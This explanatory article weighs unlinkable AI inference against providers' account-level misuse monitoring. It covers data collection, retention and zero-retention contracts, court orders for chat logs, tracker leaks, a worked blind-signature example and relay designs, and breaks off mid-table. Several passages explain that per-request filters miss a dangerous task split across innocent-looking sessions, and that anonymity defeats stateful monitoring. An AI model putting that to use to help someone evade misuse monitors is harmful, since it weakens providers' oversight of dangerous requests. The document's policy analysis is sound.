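# Anonymous, unlinkable use of AI models and account-level monitoring for misuse

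## What a provider learns when someone queries a model

Most people who use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, send their requests, or prompts, over the internet to a provider, a company that computes the replies on its own servers. Computing a reply is called inference. Because every prompt passes through its machines, the provider can look for people who use the model for fraud, hacking or more serious misuse. One method is account-level monitoring, which means looking for misuse in an account's combined activity over many sessions.

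The same records also contain a lot of information about everyone else. Some researchers and companies therefore want to offer unlinkable inference, in which the provider cannot link queries to a person or to that person's other sessions. The provider would still read and answer each prompt, but it would have no account history to examine. How much privacy users would gain and how much monitoring the provider would lose both depend on what the provider learns today.

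### What arrives with a prompt

Take a person who pays for ChatGPT, logs in on a laptop and asks a question about a medicine. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), in its May version, the company collects the following from consumer users:

- the text of the prompt, with any files, images, audio or data from connected services
- account details, including name, contact information, login credentials and date of birth
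- payment information and a history of transactions
- the network (IP) address, from which OpenAI estimates the user's general location
- the device's name, operating system, identifiers and browser
- the date and time of the request, and what the user does in the product

Other providers collect much the same. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also covers the user's internet service provider and "probabilistic identifiers", which can suggest, but not prove, that two visits came from the same device. Providers can collect much more on phones. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the system permissions and device data that Google collects may include call and message logs, contacts, installed apps and the contents of the screen. When a business calls a model from its own software through an application programming interface (API), the provider usually sees the account of the business,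 which in turn sees the users.

Ken Liu of Stanford and Erik Chi of the University of Michigan are doctoral students who build an unlinkable chat service. In *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, an interview on the podcast The Brave Technologist, they describe what happens after a user sends a prompt. The provider receives it in readable form. Software probably classifies it as harmful or harmless, and staff can read it if the company decides to let them. If a memory feature is on, Chi expects that a model also summarises the finished conversation and updates a profile of the user. Liu adds that the account, the time and the device often matter more than any single prompt, because they let the provider group prompts by sender.

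Providers also store the chats they receive. OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT chats in the account until the user deletes them, then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company applies the same 30-day period to chats that Claude's consumer users delete, but it may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user lets it train on them. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period. It keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

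All three companies make exceptions for security and for legal duties. In The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, a court order temporarily overrode the deletion schedule that OpenAI promises its users.

### Identity, linkage and content

A system can hide three separate things from a provider: who sent a prompt (identity), whether two prompts came from the same user (linkage), and what a prompt says (content). A provider can link prompts without knowing the user's name. Four common terms are more exact than "privacy", which is easy to treat as a single quantity because an ordinary account gives the provider all three at once.

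Anonymity hides identity. Someone who asks a chatbot one question from a library's shared computer, without logging in, is anonymous to the provider.

Pseudonymity replaces a person's name with a lasting identifier (a pseudonym), which hides their identity but still links their activity. Signed-out use of ChatGPT can work this way. OpenAI uses cookies, small files in the browser, to keep a signed-out user's preferences across sessions, so it can recognise a returning browser without knowing the user's name.

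Unlinkability hides whether queries came from the same user. Suppose a user sends two questions on different days, each with a fresh one-time pass and from a network address that thousands of people share. The provider receives both questions, but neither the passes nor the addresses show that they came from the same person.

Confidentiality hides the content of queries, but the provider can still know exactly who the customer is. For example, a bank might have a named account with a provider whose hardware prevents staff from reading the bank's prompts.

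A provider that knows who sent each prompt can also group the prompts by sender. It can also link prompts without knowing the sender's identity, which matters for monitoring because the provider can follow a pseudonym's behaviour for months without learning whose it is. Unlinkable inference prevents the provider from identifying senders or linking their prompts, but leaves the content visible. Liu also requires that the intermediary service see neither the user's identity nor the prompts, since otherwise that information would collect there.

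A prompt can identify its sender even when no account is attached to it. Liu contrasts two kinds of prompt. Someone who pastes in a CV and then holds an hour-long therapy conversation has revealed their identity in the text, so stripping the metadata will not help. But many residents might ask where to find antidepressants in Palo Alto, and that question becomes sensitive only when the provider knows which resident asked it. Unlinkable inference is meant for the second kind of prompt.

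### Temporary chats

The privacy setting that most users meet first is a temporary or "incognito" chat. It changes whether the chat appears in the user's history, whether it is used for training, and sometimes how long it is stored, but it hides none of the three things from the provider at the time of the query.

OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that a temporary chat stays out of the user's history, creates no memories, and is not used for training unless the user later saves it. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. ChatGPT may also use information from earlier conversations for limited safety and security purposes, even when the user has turned memory off, so a temporary chat may still be linked to earlier ones.

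Google keeps temporary Gemini chats with the user's account for 72 hours, and human reviewers may still help check them to protect the company, its users and the public. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic retains incognito chats for 30 days for safety, or longer if the customer's retention policy requires it. Account owners can export these chats, so the employer may also be able to read them.

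ChatGPT's version keeps conversations out of training and out of sight of anyone who later opens the account, so Chi goes too far in calling it "a scam". Liu describes it as closer to a feature of the interface than to something a user could verify, which fits the policies better.

### Zero data retention

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a stronger promise that providers make by contract, mostly to businesses that use the API. With ZDR, Anthropic stores neither prompts nor responses once it has returned the answer, according to its *API and data retention*. Without it, Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?*. OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. ZDR is not available on consumer plans,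 and OpenAI grants its own version only to customers it has approved.

Providers can still keep some content under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session. OpenAI retains images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and legally required reports. The contract also covers only content, so the provider still knows which customer sent each request, can link that customer's requests to each other, and bills for them. It also has the text in readable form while the model processes it.

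It does, however, limit the kind of monitor a provider can run. A per-request monitor judges one request or conversation without the user's other activity. A stateful monitor judges new requests together with earlier ones, so somebody has to store the earlier requests or something derived from them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the company's existing ZDR-compatible checks as evaluating each interaction individually.

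Anthropic decided that checking each request separately was not enough for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026 it has required, by default, that conversations with what it calls Covered Models be kept for at least 30 days. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and that an espionage or extortion campaign may show up only across many requests. By default no employee can read the stored conversations. If the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

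Many customers objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Microsoft had restricted internal use of the models and that regulated firms in finance, health care and law had been unable to adopt them. Anthropic responded by planning to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by offering ZDR in the interim. The headline overstates the change, because thirty-day retention remains the default on all six models. The interim offer covers only the Fable models, for eligible customers' own internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

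OpenAI offers zero data retention (ZDR) on GPT-6 Astra to eligible API customers, subject to approval, but may withdraw ZDR on a model from a particular customer after written notice. It may then keep that customer's flagged content and have people read it if it judges this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It is also introducing automated checks that examine related interactions together without showing the text to staff.

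### Who learns what in five arrangements

Hiding identity, linkage or content from the provider requires a different technical arrangement, usually involving another party. The simplest is a relay, a server between user and provider that hides the user's network address. In one common form, the relay's operator buys access to the model and forwards its customers' prompts. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) compares such services to a VPN for prompts. These services work with nearly any model, but users must trust the operator not to mishandle what it sees, without formal proof that it doesn't.

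Blind signatures can reduce that trust. They let a seller sign an access token without seeing it, so the seller cannot later match the token to its buyer. Confidential computing protects content by running the model on hardware that hides its data from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running. Pham and colleagues note that it is available only for certain models or providers. The last option is to download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it on one's own machine.

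| Arrangement | Who learns identity | Who learns linkage | Who learns content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Trusted relay | Relay | Relay | Relay and provider |
| Relay with blind-signed tokens | The token seller may know who paid and the relay sees a network address, but neither can match these to a prompt | Nobody, from the tokens; the relay may notice repeated connections from one address | Provider only, if encryption keeps the prompt from the relay |
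| Confidential computing, with an ordinary account | Provider | Provider | Nobody at the provider, only the program inside the protected hardware |
| Model run at home | Nobody else | Nobody else | Nobody else |

The entries apply when the system works as designed and the parties do not pool their records. They exclude anything the text of a prompt reveals about its author. Arrangements can be combined, and a relay in front of confidential computing could in principle hide all three things from the provider. Running a model at home is the simplest way to hide them, but the user gives up the strongest closed models. Liu thinks open-weight models can already handle most personal questions, leaving perhaps ten or twenty for a stronger remote model. When a model runs at home, no provider can monitor its use.

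### Three sessions

Suppose a provider receives three sessions in one week. In the first, someone asks for a textbook explanation of a process. In the second, someone asks which of several ordinary materials will tolerate certain conditions. In the third, someone asks why one step keeps failing. Students, buyers and technicians ask questions like these every day, so a monitor that checks each request separately will nearly always be right to allow all three.

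If one person sent all three sessions, together they might amount to work on something dangerous that the model would have refused to help with if asked outright. A provider that links sessions by account can compare them and investigate further. Under unlinkable inference, it receives the same words but has no account record to show whether they came from one person or three. But account linking would also connect another user's questions about a medicine, a debt and a divorce, and the provider links everyone's sessions before it knows which ones matter.

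## The case for unlinkable inference

The best-known advocates of unlinkable inference are Liu and Chi, who founded the Open Anonymity Project to build it. Others work in cryptocurrency and human rights. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, propose a way to pay for AI queries without revealing who is paying. The Human Rights Foundation, a non-profit that supports dissidents under authoritarian governments, recommends encrypted and anonymous chatbots in its guide *AI for Individual Rights*.

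Put together, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People tell chatbots things that they would never have typed into a search engine.
2. A few companies hold the records of these conversations.
3. A company's promise to protect the records can fail, because the company may change it, an intruder may steal the data, or a court may override it.
4. It is therefore safer if nobody holds a record that connects the questions to the person who asked them.

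### What people tell a chatbot

People hold therapy sessions with chatbots, which nobody did with Google Search, as Liu points out on The Brave Technologist. They also bring chatbots the questions they once took to a tax consultant, so records that were once scattered among many professionals and websites now collect in one account. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* puts weekly users of its models at over a billion.

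Advertising gives companies a reason to use the data they hold about users. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot now show ads in the chat, and that Meta uses conversations with Meta AI to target ads on Facebook and Instagram. Claude, Perplexity and the Gemini app had no ads as of 6 December 2026, though Google was hiring someone to bring them to Gemini. *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes an OpenAI cookie that appears designed to connect people's activity on advertisers' websites to their ChatGPT accounts. The investigators did not observe the final match, which would happen on OpenAI's servers.

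Chi worries about influence as well as exposure. He expects personal AI agents to become the way people reach most of the internet, and a company that runs such an agent could decide what to show each user and what to hide. Unlinkability would only partly prevent this. It would stop a provider from tailoring answers to a user's history, but the provider could still slant the answers it gives to everyone.

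### Which questions it protects

Liu calls questions like the one about antidepressants in Palo Alto identity-bound, and questions whose text identifies the asker, like the pasted CV, content-bound. A commenter on Crapis and Buterin's proposal gives another identity-bound example, in which someone asks a model about a local restaurant and, in a separate conversation, how to overthrow the Iranian government. If the provider can link the two conversations, it can tell where a dissident likes to eat.

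Unlinkable inference protects that person by breaking the connection between the two conversations. The documentation for the Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat* says that an observer could not tell whether 100 requests came from 100 people or from one. The service issues a new access key for each session, not for each message, so messages within a session can still be linked to each other.

A conversation can therefore start identity-bound and become content-bound as the user adds an employer, a street or a diagnosis. Users are poor judges of when this happens. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a language model could infer about the writers of short texts, and the participants did little better than chance.

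For content-bound questions, Liu proposes a second tool, an open-weight model that would run on the user's own device or in protected hardware. It would hold the user's personal details and send a stronger remote model only what each task needs. Liu compares it to a billionaire's secretary, who knows about the divorce and the tax returns but mentions neither when booking a flight. The project was still developing this tool when Liu described it in May 2026, so the protection available today mainly covers identity-bound questions.

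Another commenter on the payment proposal thinks it is futile, because people who use such a service for long enough will be identifiable from their prompts. A third replies that hiding the payer and hiding the content are separate problems, and that people still use encrypted web connections even though websites can recognise their browsers by other means. This is a reasonable defence of the design, but it is still unclear how much anonymity a regular user would keep.

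### Court orders for chat logs

A copyright case provides the strongest evidence that promises can fail. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles. The newspaper and other publishers then sought users' conversations to see whether ChatGPT was reproducing their work. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, including chats that users had deleted.

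The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save new chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving the logs of accounts associated with web domains that the publishers had listed. OpenAI found those accounts by searching its records, which it could do only because it links chats to accounts.

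A second dispute was over handing the conversations over. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million and turned down its offer to search for the relevant chats and produce only those. She considered users' privacy, but Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) says she was satisfied by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting how the parties could use the material. She and the Times also pointed out that Anthropic had been willing to produce five million conversations in a case of its own. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected OpenAI's privacy objection.

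In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also allege that OpenAI had assembled about 78 million anonymised chats for its own use before the lawsuit began, according to Syzov's *OpenAI Hid Evidence in the ChatGPT Copyright Lawsuit* (2026, in Ukrainian). Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were still waiting in early November for a ruling on the main copyright question.

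Almost none of the people who wrote these chats had anything to do with the lawsuit. If they had used unlinkable inference, the court could still have ordered OpenAI to save and disclose the text, but OpenAI could not have linked it to their accounts. That protection would not have depended on a judge to require it or on OpenAI to apply it. However, unlinkable inference does not remove personal details inside the conversations, which OpenAI also masked before producing them.

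Police can demand that an AI provider identify the person who wrote a prompt. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user behind particular prompts. Federal agents had learned of the prompts while talking undercover to the suspected administrator of a child abuse website. Under unlinkable inference, OpenAI could not have matched the prompts to anyone. This would protect dissidents, as advocates intend, but it would also have protected this suspect.

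### Trackers and breaches

Conversations also reach outsiders without any court order. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined the websites of nine chat services and the Android apps of the eight that have one. They found that 44 outside organisations received data and that every service used at least one advertising or tracking company.

Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps sent trackers material from conversations, such as titles, web addresses, prompts or screenshots. They often sent a lasting user identifier with it, which would let the tracking company connect the material to a person. Some services also gave conversations permanent web addresses that anyone could open, so a tracker that received the address could read the whole exchange. Some trackers started only after the user accepted non-essential cookies.

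These leaks happen in the user's browser or app, so a relay cannot prevent them. Someone who hides their network address but uses the provider's ordinary website would still load its trackers. The Open Anonymity Project avoids this by supplying its own chat program, which runs in the browser and stores the chat history there.

Account records can also leak without the chats. In November 2025 an intruder broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. BeyondMachines' *OpenAI reports third party data breach affecting API Users* says the breach exposed limited information about API account holders but no chats.

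A larger test concerned the companies that run models on behalf of others. Many developers reach these companies through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to a range of providers. Over several months the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web address and a fake set of login keys, so if anyone used either, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read. The account in anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) gives the main results:

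- At least three providers showed signs of a breach, and none of them knew until Dragos told them.
- At one of the three, an intruder took every request that Dragos sent during certain short periods and tried some of the keys within hours.
- At the other two, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked for zero data retention.
- One Chinese lab's systems opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero retention.

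The Chinese developer MiniMax later said that its security monitoring had been extracting web addresses from some forwarded requests and opening some of them. It switched the mechanism off and said it had found no sign that prompts had otherwise reached third parties. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 model endpoints from its zero-retention list, some of them as a precaution.

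The Dragos test supports the claim that promises fail, but it supports unlinkability less strongly. A password in a prompt is just as useful to a thief who does not know who wrote it. Intermediaries can also add risk, because every company that handles a readable prompt on its way to the model could leak it. The Open Anonymity Project's own chat program, for example, sends requests through OpenRouter.

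### Unpublished research

Two disputes in autumn 2026 raised the fear that a lab might benefit from what researchers type into its models. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied seeing the work and said that the prompts Buckmaster had given its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

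The same month, Anthropic announced that a team of Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was essentially the same as an unpublished finding the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

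No evidence has emerged in either dispute that a lab used a researcher's chats. Unlinkable inference would make it harder for staff to look up a particular rival's sessions, but an unpublished proof is valuable no matter who sent it, so researchers with this worry need confidentiality more than anonymity.

### Whether being watched changes what people ask

Advocates also argue that people hold back when they know someone is keeping a record. The best-known evidence predates chatbots. *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, compared visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the scale of US internet surveillance. Visits fell sharply afterward. Reading about these subjects was legal, so Penney concluded that fear of surveillance had deterred some readers.

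This suggests what might happen with chatbots, but in that case a government was watching and people were reading a public encyclopedia. The argument is also in tension with the claim that people confide in chatbots more than they ever did in search engines, since they do so while logged in. Both could be true if only a minority of users, asking about politics, crime or their health, give the records much thought. Unlinkable inference would then matter most to a small group, and providers' logs would not show the questions they had avoided asking.

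### Whether anyone wants it

One commenter told Crapis and Buterin that there is "really no market" for their system. The commenter argued that people who care about privacy will run models on their own machines, and that large companies already keep their data with Google or Microsoft. Another replied that hosting a top model at home costs on the order of $50,000, and that the models they could run on a high-end home computer were far worse.

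Prices offer some evidence, although mostly from services that hide content rather than identity. Confer, a private chatbot from Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike, costs $35 a month, much more than ChatGPT Plus, according to TechCrunch's *Moxie Marlinspike has a privacy-conscious alternative to ChatGPT*. But Trends.vc's *Blind AI* notes that a competitor, Tinfoil, charges the same as ChatGPT Plus, and argues that if privacy costs nothing extra, companies can make it the default and users don't have to seek it out.

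Liu similarly thinks users may lose nothing by switching, since a model's replies are the same whether or not the provider knows who is asking. This is a little too optimistic, because his users give up the provider's memory features until the "secretary" exists. He also reports that early users have asked for more access and that some wanted to sell the service themselves. But the service was free at the time because a university paid for it, so its popularity is weak evidence of what people would pay. The clearest demand so far came from the regulated firms that refused Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, and they wanted their data deleted, not their names hidden.

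### Whether contracts are enough

If the problem is stored data, a contract that forbids storage might solve it without anonymity. The New York Times case supports this objection. The preservation order did not affect OpenAI's zero-retention customers because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he expected the order to push some API customers towards other companies, so competition may also reward providers that keep their promises.

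Advocates can reply that most people cannot get such a contract, and that providers can withdraw it from those who do. The Dragos findings also show that a customer may be unable to tell whether a provider is keeping its word. Those failures occurred at companies behind an intermediary, though, and Dragos advises that dealing directly with the company that runs the model gives the smallest exposure. For a business with bargaining power and a reliable provider, a contract probably protects more than unlinkability would, because it covers the content. Unlinkability has more to offer an individual on a consumer plan, who must otherwise accept the provider's policy and any changes to it.

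### What advocates say about misuse

Advocates answer the worry about misuse by pointing out that the provider can still read every prompt. It can run the same filters on an anonymous request as on any other, and the model can still refuse.

Crapis and Buterin would add a financial penalty. Each user would put down a deposit, and the provider could destroy part of it if it caught the user asking for something forbidden, such as instructions for building a weapon. The provider could not keep the money, so it would gain nothing from false accusations. A public record of each penalty would let outsiders check how often the provider imposed them, without revealing who had paid.

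Both the filters and the deposit work only when a user asks for something visibly forbidden, so neither would stop a dangerous project split across three innocent-looking sessions.

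## How unlinkable inference works

Before a provider spends money answering a request, it needs to know that somebody has paid. Normally it checks the account that the request came from, which also tells it who is asking. Unlinkable inference replaces the account with one-time passes called tokens. (They have nothing to do with the fragments of text, also called tokens, that language models process.)

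A simple token could be a random number with the seller's digital signature on it. When a customer used the token, the seller would check the signature and refuse any number it had not signed. But if the seller recorded which number it had signed for which customer, the token would be no more anonymous than an account. Blind signatures prevent the seller from linking tokens to customers in this way.

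### Signing a number without seeing it

The cryptographer David Chaum invented blind signatures in the early 1980s for a form of electronic cash. Chaum compared them to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The customer writes a number on a slip of paper, seals it in the envelope and gives it to the seller. The seller signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip. When the slip turns up later, the seller recognises the signature but has not seen the number before.

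The digital version often uses RSA, a common signature system. The signer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. To sign a message m, the signer raises m to the power d, divides by n and keeps only the remainder. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and again taking the remainder, which gives back m.

Take n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose that Alice wants a signature on the token number 5.

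1. Alice picks a secret blinding factor, 2. She cubes it to get 8 and multiplies by her token number, which gives 40. Dividing by 33 leaves 7, and she sends 7 to the signer.
2. The signer checks that Alice has paid and signs the 7. Seven to the seventh power is 823,543, which leaves a remainder of 28. The signer sends back 28.
3. Alice divides by her blinding factor. Half of 28 is 14, and this is her signature on 5.
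4. Later, someone hands in the number 5 with the signature 14. The signer cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the token is genuine.

The method works because raising a number to the power d undoes raising it to the power e. Alice sent m × rᵉ, where r is her blinding factor. The signer raised this to the power d, which gave mᵈ × r. Alice then divided by r to get mᵈ, the same signature the signer would have produced if she had shown it the 5.

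The signer recorded that Alice sent 7 and received 28, but cannot use this to link the token to her. Suppose a second customer, Bob, sent 10. If his blinding factor was 29, he also has a token numbered 5 with the signature 14. The signer cannot tell whether the token came from Alice with a factor of 2 or from Bob with a factor of 29. For any blinded number that is not a multiple of 3 or 11, exactly one blinding factor produces it from the token 5, and customers choose their factors at random. Even a faster computer could not identify the customer, because the records don't contain the necessary information.

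### Real keys and padding

These numbers are far too small for real use. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11, work out that d is 7, and sign as many tokens as they like. Real services use values of n with more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time.

Long keys alone would not stop forgery. A forger could pick any number as a signature, say 4, and cube it to get 64, which leaves a remainder of 31. The pair 31 and 4 then passes the check, although the signer never signed anything. A customer with two genuine tokens could also multiply them to make a third. RFC 9474, the 2023 specification for RSA blind signatures, prevents both kinds of forgery. The customer's software scrambles the token number and pads it into a fixed format before blinding it. The signer later accepts only signatures on numbers in that format, which a forger has practically no chance of producing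 by accident.

A dishonest signer could link a token to a customer by using a different key for each customer and then checking whose key matches the returned token. Customers can detect this if they are able to check that everyone has the same public key. LLM-Tor, an open-source service that sells anonymous access to models, lists its public keys in the source code of its desktop program so that customers can compare them.

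### Tokens with a date on them

Because the seller cannot see the token it signs, it cannot write an expiry date on the token or limit its use to a cheaper model. One solution is to use a separate key for each kind of token. Another is a partially blind signature, which covers both a hidden number and a public note that the buyer and seller can read.

Mao, Liao and colleagues (2024) used partially blind signatures in an early design for unlinkable use of language models. The public note holds the expiry date and the type of model. They describe one scheme for customers who pay per request and another for subscribers. Subscriptions are harder to make unlinkable, because showing the same token every time would link all of a subscriber's requests. The design relies on Tor, a network that passes traffic through a chain of volunteers' servers, to hide the user's IP address.

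If the public note is attached carelessly, a customer may be able to change it. Aquamarine Oak (2025), a user of the AI service Venice, asked the company to let customers pay for requests with blind-signed payment notes, and Venice put the request in its backlog. Venice would multiply the customer's blinded number by a code for the payment note's value and period, then sign the product. But the customer chooses the hidden number, so a dishonest customer could pick one that cancels the code for a small payment note and substitutes the code for a large one. More careful schemes prevent this, for example by deriving a different public exponent e from each public note.

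A public note on a token also reduces the number of people who could have bought it. Suppose 3,000 people buy tokens in a month. If the note gives only the month of purchase, the token could belong to any of them. Giving the day reduces the number to about 100, and also naming one of five models reduces it to about 20. Tokens have to come in standard amounts too, because a customer with an unusual balance would be easy to recognise.

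### From a ticket to a reply

The Open Anonymity Project calls its tokens tickets. A user exchanges each ticket for a temporary key to a model, in four steps:

1. The user obtains the right to some tickets. In a paid service, this is where they would buy credits with a card in their own name. Open Anonymity was not yet charging in May 2026.
2. The chat program in the user's browser makes up random ticket numbers, blinds them and sends them for signing. It then removes the blinding factors and stores the finished tickets.
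3. When the user wants to chat, the program hands a ticket to a station, a server whose operator has an account with OpenRouter. The station checks the signature and returns a short-lived access key. It must also keep a list of spent tickets, because otherwise people could copy a ticket and use it again.
4. The chat program uses the key to send the session's prompts to OpenRouter, which passes them to the company that runs the model. The next session needs another ticket and gets another key.

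Each organisation sees a different part of this:

| Organisation | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket issuer | Who received tickets, when and how many | The ticket numbers, and what anyone did with them |
| Station | That a ticket is valid, when it arrived, the network address it came from, and which key the station gave out for it | Who received the ticket, and the prompts |
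| OpenRouter and the model's provider | The prompts in one session, and that they came through the station's account | Who received the ticket, and which other sessions are theirs |

The last row holds only if the user hides their network address with Tor, a VPN or a relay that carries only encrypted traffic. If the browser connects to OpenRouter directly, OpenRouter sees the address and can use it to link sessions.

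The station cannot read the prompts because they never pass through it. The reference code that Open Anonymity publishes for stations only has to handle keys, and anyone can use it to set up their own station. Liu said on The Brave Technologist that the chat program is also faster because it has no server of its own between the user and the model.

A dishonest station could still try to read users' prompts through its account, for example by changing the privacy settings so that OpenRouter logs the prompts. The Open Anonymity Project therefore runs a verifier, a program that uses OpenRouter's interface to check that each station owns the keys it gives out and has the right privacy settings. The verifier's code is public and runs on the kind of protected hardware used for confidential computing.

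Users of the web version have to trust the chat program, because it makes the tickets, handles the prompts, and comes from the project's own website. The project's claim that users need not trust any part of the system it operates is therefore a little too strong. Users could avoid this by inspecting the public code and running their own copy. The verifier checks only the stations, so it cannot detect what OpenRouter or the model's provider does with a prompt after receiving it.

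Protected hardware has limits too. OpenRouter dropped three providers after the Dragos test and had not named them by 1 December 2026, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. But Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that one was apparently Phala, which runs models only in protected hardware. The hardware can certify which code is running, but somebody still has to compare that code with the published version and check it for flaws.

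### Oblivious HTTP

Tokens hide who paid, but hiding the user's network address requires a separate method. An ordinary relay can hide the address, but it may be able to read whatever it forwards. Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard, avoids this problem by dividing the work between two servers, a relay and a gateway, which different organisations should run.

The user's software encrypts the whole request with the gateway's public key and sends it to the relay. The relay removes the user's address and forwards the encrypted request. The gateway decrypts it, gets an answer from the model, and sends the encrypted answer back through the relay. The relay's operator can see the user's address and the time and size of the message, while the gateway's operator can read the text but can't see where it came from.

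OpenGradient, a blockchain-based AI service, runs its gateway in protected hardware. When the gateway starts, it generates its encryption key inside the hardware, which certifies that the key belongs to the approved program. The user's software checks this certificate before encrypting anything. According to OpenGradient, the software encrypts the model's name and all the settings along with the messages, so the relay cannot tell which model someone is using. If the model belongs to another company, such as OpenAI, the gateway has to send that company the prompt in readable form.

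Oblivious HTTP does not make payment anonymous. If the encrypted request contained an ordinary account key, the gateway could identify the sender as soon as it decrypted the message. A paid service therefore needs both a relay and an anonymous way to pay.

### The services in use

Most people who want anonymity from an AI provider use a much simpler tool, a relay they have to trust. Duck.ai, a well-known example from the search company DuckDuckGo, forwards prompts to several companies' models and does not require an account. *Your AI Privacy Toolkit* (Caplan, 2026) recommends it for keeping a chat private. Pham and colleagues list Brave Leo, AnonChatGPT, Venice and PayPerQ as similar services.

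DuckDuckGo can see the user's IP address and prompt together, but using it as an intermediary may still improve privacy if it has less reason than the model provider to collect data.

Some relays collect even less information about their customers. The Human Rights Foundation tells dissidents that PayPerQ and Routstr accept Bitcoin and let people sign up without personal details, but it describes the resulting anonymity as partial. A customer who tops up the same balance every month is pseudonymous to the relay, which can still link all their sessions.

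LLM-Tor combines a relay with blind-signed tokens. Customers buy credits under their own names, exchange them for tokens, and later send each token with a prompt through Tor. Unlike an Open Anonymity station, LLM-Tor's server receives the prompt in readable form and passes it through a moderation service before forwarding it to the model.

LLM-Tor also adds two longer-lived tokens to each request, one permanent and one that changes monthly, so that it can block people who abuse the service. Both are blind-signed, so they do not reveal a name, but they let LLM-Tor link all the requests from one customer. This makes the service pseudonymous at the relay, although the model's provider still sees only LLM-Tor's account.

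An earlier design, *ProxyGPT* (Pham, Sheffey and colleagues, 2024), proposed using volunteers instead of a company as the intermediary. Volunteers would submit other people's prompts to chatbots from their own browsers and accounts. The provider would see the volunteer's name, and the volunteer would see the prompt but not who wrote it. Volunteers could refuse to send a prompt. But the provider could identify and restrict the volunteers' accounts, and few people would want a stranger's questions in their own chat history.

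The four designs in use in 2026 differ in who can read a prompt on its way to the provider and in what it would take to trace it:

| Design | Example | Who can read the prompt on the way | What could connect it to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted relay | Duck.ai | The relay | The relay's own records |
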